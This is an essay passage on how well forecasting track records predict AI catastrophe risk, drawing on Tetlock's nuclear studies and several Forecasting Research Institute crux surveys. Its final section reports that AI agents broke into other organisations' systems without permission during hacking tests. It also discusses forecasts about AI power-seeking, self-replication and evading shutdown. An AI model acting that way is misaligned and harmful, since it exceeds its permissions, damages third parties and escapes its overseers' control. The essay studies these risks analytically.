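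Forecasters became less accurate as the period lengthened, but the specialists in nuclear proliferation kept an advantage. Their average Brier score across all periods was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the others were wrong 45% of the time, so the specialists didn't get their results by predicting nuclear weapons everywhere.

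On questions about borders, specialists and other forecasters effectively tied, scoring 0.097 and 0.092. Everyone's errors also grew 2.5 times as fast with time as they did on proliferation. Long-range forecasting skill evidently exists, but even within world politics it depended on the subject.

The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Most spent about an hour on the proliferation questions, or roughly a minute per country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of answers were zero. This scale is nearly useless for small risks, because someone who puts a risk at 4% and someone who puts it at 0.01% should both answer zero.

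In 1997, Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is the study's closest question to one about catastrophe. The table shows the average answers and what each group's ten-year answer would imply if the risk stayed constant. If the yearly risk is f, the risk over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a 1% yearly risk becomes a 63% risk over a century.

| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Implied by their 10-year answer | Others | Implied by their 10-year answer |
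|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | | 13% | |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists expected less risk of nuclear war over 10 and 25 years, and none occurred, so they scored better. But the two groups' forecasts for 2047 and 2097 were almost the same, so it makes no difference which group we trust for those years. The researchers concluded that they couldn't use forecasting skill to reduce uncertainty about nuclear war over the century.

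The specialists' answers were close to what a constant risk implies, while the others' long-run answers were much lower than their short-run ones would suggest. The calculation exaggerates this shortfall somewhat, because it applies the formula to averages of people who disagreed. Still, it shows one way to examine a catastrophe estimate without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance by 2100. A constant risk would imply only about 1.8% by 2100, so she must think the risk will grow, and others can ask her when and why.

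The specialists' better scores on nuclear war can also be explained by how forecasts are scored. When an event doesn't happen, the forecaster who gave it the lowest probability gets the best score, whatever her reasons. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Similarly, until there is an AI catastrophe, sceptics will have the better score on every question about whether one has happened yet.

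Tetlock and colleagues recommend log scores for questions about catastrophes, to give forecasters a reason to take small probabilities seriously. But until the catastrophe happens, the lowest estimate still gets the best score, so log scores don't help us choose between forecasters.

### What could carry over

Some habits learned from short-run forecasting should still help people estimate the risk of catastrophe. Someone who has found that events she called nearly impossible happen 5% of the time has good reason to distrust her own 0.01% estimate for a catastrophe. She may not know the right number, but she can stop treating her feeling of certainty as evidence. The improvement may be limited, because the people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained in calibration improved on only some other tasks.

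Practice can also teach people how to judge sources. A forecaster who has seen companies report scores from the best of several attempts, or from their own software, knows what to check when a company reports that a model is safe. But suspicion can go too far. In AI Digest's survey, the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

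Epoch AI thinks suspicion of OpenAI explains only a small part of this error. One way for a model to reach "high" was to help people with basic training in a relevant field create such a threat. Respondents mostly doubted that models could do this, and many focused on another way to qualify, which was to invent an entirely new kind of threat. This feedback is more directly relevant to catastrophe than a mathematics score is, because it concerns what people could do with a capable model. But it came from a company's assessment of its own product, and a model that could help someone make a weapon may not have led anyone to make one.

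People who underestimated capability can correct that error in their catastrophe estimates. If everyone in a group gave capable AI a 60% chance and should have said 90%, they should all multiply their catastrophe estimates by 1.5, unless they also change their minds about harm or failure. The group's estimate would improve, but the ranking of its members by worry would stay the same, so feedback can improve catastrophe estimates without showing whose to trust.

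A stronger argument for listening to the people who predicted fast progress concerns how they reasoned. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters usually do better by starting from how often something has happened and adjusting slightly for the present case than by reasoning from first principles and big ideas. AI may be an exception, because the big idea that models reliably improve with more computing power and data has worked very well. Some of the people who relied on that idea also expect AI to be dangerous, and they reached that view by similar reasoning. If their way of thinking worked where most people's failed, perhaps it deserves more trust on the question of danger too.

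How much accurate forecasts of AI progress should raise our trust in a person's catastrophe estimate depends on whether the two rest on the same assumptions. Suppose a theory implies both fast progress and danger, and we give it a 20% chance. If fast progress was certain under the theory and had a 40% chance otherwise, seeing it should raise the theory's probability to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40), or 38%. Our estimate of danger should rise as well. But a person can believe that computing power improves models without believing that capable models will escape human control. If the prediction of danger needs extra assumptions about what AI systems will want or what governments will do, fast progress hasn't tested them. Many people who build AI expected it to improve quickly and still think people can control it.

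### A further test: AI systems that forecast

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. Because they can answer thousands of questions, researchers can use them to test more thoroughly whether skill on one kind of question carries over to another.

On ordinary questions, the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters in accuracy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In the top system, from the company Cassi AI, several models research a question and make forecasts, and another model combines them. The institute couldn't reject the hypothesis that this system was exactly as accurate as superforecasters (p = 0.41). However, the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has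 to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the questions meant to require judgment can be answered from sports or climate databases. It also says that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices, so a system might do well by copying the market. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but both objections matter here. Nobody could expect the same accuracy from copying a market's price for human extinction in 2100, because traders who bet on extinction couldn't collect if they were right.

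Direct contests between people and AI systems give similar results. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by an average of 1.25 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 points ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions, and an AI system came third.

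Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A conditional question asks, for example, how likely a stock-market crash would be if a particular party won the next election. The institute's researchers expect the systems to improve gradually but think they are still behind the best superforecasters. This weakness affects the forecasts that matter most in the worked example, because the chance of harm given capable AI and the chance of failing to stop it are both conditional probabilities.

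Even a good conditional forecast may not tell a policymaker what effect slowing down AI development would have. If companies slow down only after serious accidents, catastrophe could be more likely in cases where they slow down, even if slowing down reduces the risk. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times. They can then compare an AI system's forecast of the change's effect with the actual effect, which nobody can do with history.

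AI systems also seem to struggle to forecast AI, as people do. In summer 2026, shortly before OpenAI announced its still unconfirmed Navier–Stokes solution, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Some experts think the errors since 2022 amount to one large, correlated miss, which good forecasters should sometimes expect. Others suspect the usual forecasting methods don't work on AI. If they are right, a system's excellent record on elections and prices gives little reason to trust its view of AI risk.

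Astral Codex Ten's author asked the institute's researchers whether telling a system to assume rapid AI progress would fix this. They said the system would just raise its answers to every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply. A person who had underestimated a year's progress on benchmarks could make the same mistake by raising her estimate of catastrophe along with all her other AI forecasts.

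Nobody has tested AI systems on long-range forecasts. Ideally, researchers would remove all knowledge of recent decades from a system and ask it to predict them, so they could score 25-year or 50-year forecasts immediately. They would have to make sure its training data contained no trace of later events. Also, because humanity survived those decades, the system that gave extinction the lowest probability would get the best score on that question.

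## Short-run questions chosen to bear on catastrophe

Forecasters learn little about catastrophe from benchmark results, partly because the people who write benchmark questions rarely have catastrophe in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for more informative short-run questions, which it calls cruxes. The answer to a crux would change a person's view on a larger question, in this case whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

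### How to measure a crux

Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. To be consistent, her estimate today should be the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

Estimate today = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.18

When she learns the answer, her estimate will either rise by 12 percentage points or fall by 3. The average size of the move is:

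Expected absolute change = 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.048

So she expects the answer to move her estimate by 4.8 points. For comparison, learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would move it by 29.5 points on average.

A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. If she gave the event only a 1% chance and kept the same two risk estimates, the expected change would be 0.3 points. An alarming event may also not be a crux. The code repository for Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* includes the example of a forecaster who sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attack happens, so learning the answer would not change her estimate of that risk.

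The institute's researchers use a logarithmic scale, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They then score each crux as a percentage of what the person would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux in the example above scores about 2.3%, so a low percentage doesn't mean a question is useless.

### An eight-week search

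In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI risk (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 worried participants were all domain experts. The institute found them through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

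The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Most of that movement may have had little to do with the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

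The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the end, each side could summarise the other's case much as the other side would have. This makes it harder to believe that they disagreed because they hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, as critics had suggested of participants in the 2022 tournament.

The participants proposed short-term cruxes, and the institute collected forecasts on 33 of them. The table shows six. Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people and don't have to balance as they do in the example above.

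| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance | Worried: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
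| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The worried participants would have become much less worried if alignment researchers did, whereas the median sceptic's view would not have changed at all. This is a sensible way to use other people's judgment, but the alignment researchers and superforecasters would still need some evidence to change their own minds.

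The mathematics row shows that a capability result can have little effect on risk estimates. Worried participants gave AI only a 10% chance of solving novel problems by 2030, but their median risk estimate was slightly lower if it did. The question about 4% economic growth had no value to the median member of either group. Some didn't think growth was clearly connected to AI risk, and others pointed out that the United States had grown that fast before.

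### How much of the gap a crux can close

The question about METR was the best crux for reducing disagreement between the two sides. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, a version of it would reduce their disagreement more than any other crux.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for one typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
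|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two people's probabilities for the METR finding into a single probability of 22.2%. Weighting the last two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than today's gap. They report a slightly larger reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35%, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

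If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, and the gap between them would grow to 30 points. The gap is likely to shrink only because METR probably won't find them, which would make Yael less worried.

The reduction is also small for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster expects upward and downward revisions to balance out, so if Blake and Yael had given the METR finding the same chance, the expected gap between them would have been the same as today's. The one-point reduction comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. Short-run results can therefore be expected to bring people together only to the extent that they disagree about how likely those results are. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if one question could be expected to settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree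 less already.

A sceptic's low estimate also limits how much she can expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would contradict herself if she gave more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%. But an unlikely answer could still have a large effect, since the median sceptic would raise her estimate tenfold if METR found the abilities.

Some participants would draw opposite conclusions from the same finding. Several of the worried participants thought the finding would show that AI was advancing quickly. Others said it would make them less worried, because it would mean that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

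Some questions would be expected to widen the gap between two people's forecasts. For one pair, the question about alignment researchers would widen it from 30 points to about 33. The worried member would raise or lower their forecast depending on the answer, while the sceptic, who gave catastrophe a one-in-a-billion chance, would not change theirs.

### Disagreements that 2030 can't settle

Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median worried participant 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

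The sceptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that AI would take much longer to become good at physical work. Many in the worried group thought an AI as capable as a person would soon speed up AI research and leave people far behind. They also thought many goals an AI might have would give it a reason to remove humans, who compete with it for resources. The sceptics replied that such goals are a small part of all possible goals, and they distrusted long, untested theoretical arguments.

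The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in life satisfaction.

| When a bad outcome first happens | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The totals in the table are surprisingly close, so much of the disagreement about catastrophe by 2100 is about timing. Forecasts for the year 2800 deserve little trust, and many participants said this of their own. But the table helps explain why results up to 2030 matter so little to the sceptics, who place most of the danger in later centuries.

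Even a much later and more dramatic result might not settle the argument. The worried group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But ten participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe by 2100, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would prove that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would mean that such AI would soon be dangerous.

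### Asking experts for warning signs

Participants in the 2023 project had to find their own cruxes while arguing with each other. The institute also interviewed people one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviewer asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then which earlier events would change that estimate. The answers form a conditional tree, a chain of events in which each makes the next more or less likely.

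The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimates of the risk of extinction. They did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

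This result is encouraging, but the two sets of questions had different purposes. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platforms don't choose questions for their bearing on extinction. The interviewees, by contrast, had been promised $1,000 for producing one of the most valuable questions. The forecasts also came from only eight people, who made some of them in under a minute.

Forecasters on platforms get more practice with questions about faster AI progress than with questions about harm from AI. About 48% of the platform questions concerned faster progress and 7% concerned harm, compared with 36% and 20% in the interview set.

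The most informative questions would give forecasters much less practice than benchmarks do, though. The best one asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. It scored 6.3% on the institute's scale, against 0.28% for the best platform question. The runner-up, which resolves in 2030, asked whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year. Such events would be very informative if they happened, but forecasters will probably see "no" year after year, whereas benchmark results vary. If the top question did resolve "yes", the warning would come late, after many people had died.

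One of the top five questions was a more ordinary one about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Revenue figures come out every year and have already surprised forecasters, so this kind of question may be a reasonable compromise.

The public can now answer some of these questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) collects forecasts of four indicators and of the chance of near-extinction given each one. The site can score each indicator forecast once its deadline passes, but can't score the conditional estimates until 2100.

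### Faster AI research and its consequences

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on a more specific concern, that AI will take over AI research and speed up its own development. They asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress, meaning a two-year period before 2029 with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2023. They measured progress by effective compute, which counts both additional computing power and more efficient use of it.

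The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then asked both groups to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which closed most of the gap. A hypothetical very high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, had little effect on the forecasts because many participants already expected such a score by 2027.

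The survey also covered four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of the world's energy use within a year. The median superforecaster gave each less than a 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. When the organisers asked participants to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar factors and remained far apart.

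The two groups agreed fairly well on what would count as evidence of faster AI progress, but not on what faster progress would do to the world. Most experts thought a threefold acceleration would mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it would mean AGI had arrived, and they doubted it would transform energy use because they expected physical obstacles and human intervention.

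METR calls the results only suggestive. The experts weren't typical of AI researchers, and on several questions participants' answers differed by factors of thousands. Still, the results suggest that better tests of AI research ability would improve forecasts of AI progress more than forecasts of harm.

### Ratings of dangerous abilities

A few questions closer to catastrophe have already resolved. AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. Epoch AI gives the median forecasts and results:

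| Kind of risk | Change in rating | Forecast chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But three answers from one company in one year are too few to show that forecasters are bad at such questions.

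A company's rating also doesn't measure harm. If the company adds safeguards when it raises a rating, the danger to the public could rise by less than the model's ability did, or not at all.

The organisers could use these ratings as cruxes only if they also asked each person how likely catastrophe would be if the rating rose and if it did not. Otherwise, a forecaster who wrongly expected no change would learn that she had underestimated the technology or misjudged the company, but not how that should affect her estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

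### A biological capability that arrived early

In a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters for conditional estimates. One question was about AI matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected this around 2030, but AI had already done it. Epoch AI sees the same mistake in the AI Digest respondents' low forecast for OpenAI's rating.

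The median expert in the biological study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached the virologists' level. At constant yearly rates, the chance over ten years would be 3% or 14%. An epidemic of that size would still be far short of human extinction.

These experts had stated in advance how much the news should change their minds, and the news came years earlier than most of them expected. The institute could ask them again to find out whether they now put the yearly risk near 1.5%. Some might reasonably give a lower figure, arguing that answering questions about laboratory work isn't the same as doing it, or that companies have added safeguards since. But they would have to explain why they hadn't given those reasons more weight the first time.

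### Agents that acted without permission

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Participants in the 2023 project had estimated the chance of something similar. One crux was whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking on its own initiative or getting around its developers' attempts to restrain it. The median worried participant gave this a 30% chance and the median sceptic 5%.

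The incidents may not meet the conditions. Stopping a test, pausing training or adding safeguards may not count as trying to disable a system. The agents were also taking part in tests of their hacking skills, so someone has to decide whether attacking the wrong target was power-seeking or a badly controlled exercise. The question about METR requires AI to be able to replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, so a break-in alone wouldn't settle it.

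Rosenberg and colleagues had warned of a related problem. A sceptic who imagines a question like this resolving "yes" may picture a harmless case that meets the rules on a technicality, while a worried participant may picture an AI resisting a government that is trying to turn it off. The two would then be giving conditional estimates for different events.

If the incidents did count, the participants' figures imply that they should become more worried but not much closer to agreement. The median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% without such an event and 0.20% with one. For the worried group, the figures were 17.8% and 30%. The worried group's estimate would be about 150 times the sceptics' in either case.

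After an incident like this, a sceptic can easily decide that she had always expected a few accidents, and a worried person can decide that it proved her right. The 2023 participants can't reinterpret their views as easily, because the institute has their earlier answers. It could now ask them whether they think the incidents met the conditions and what their new estimates are, then compare the changes in their estimates with the changes they predicted.
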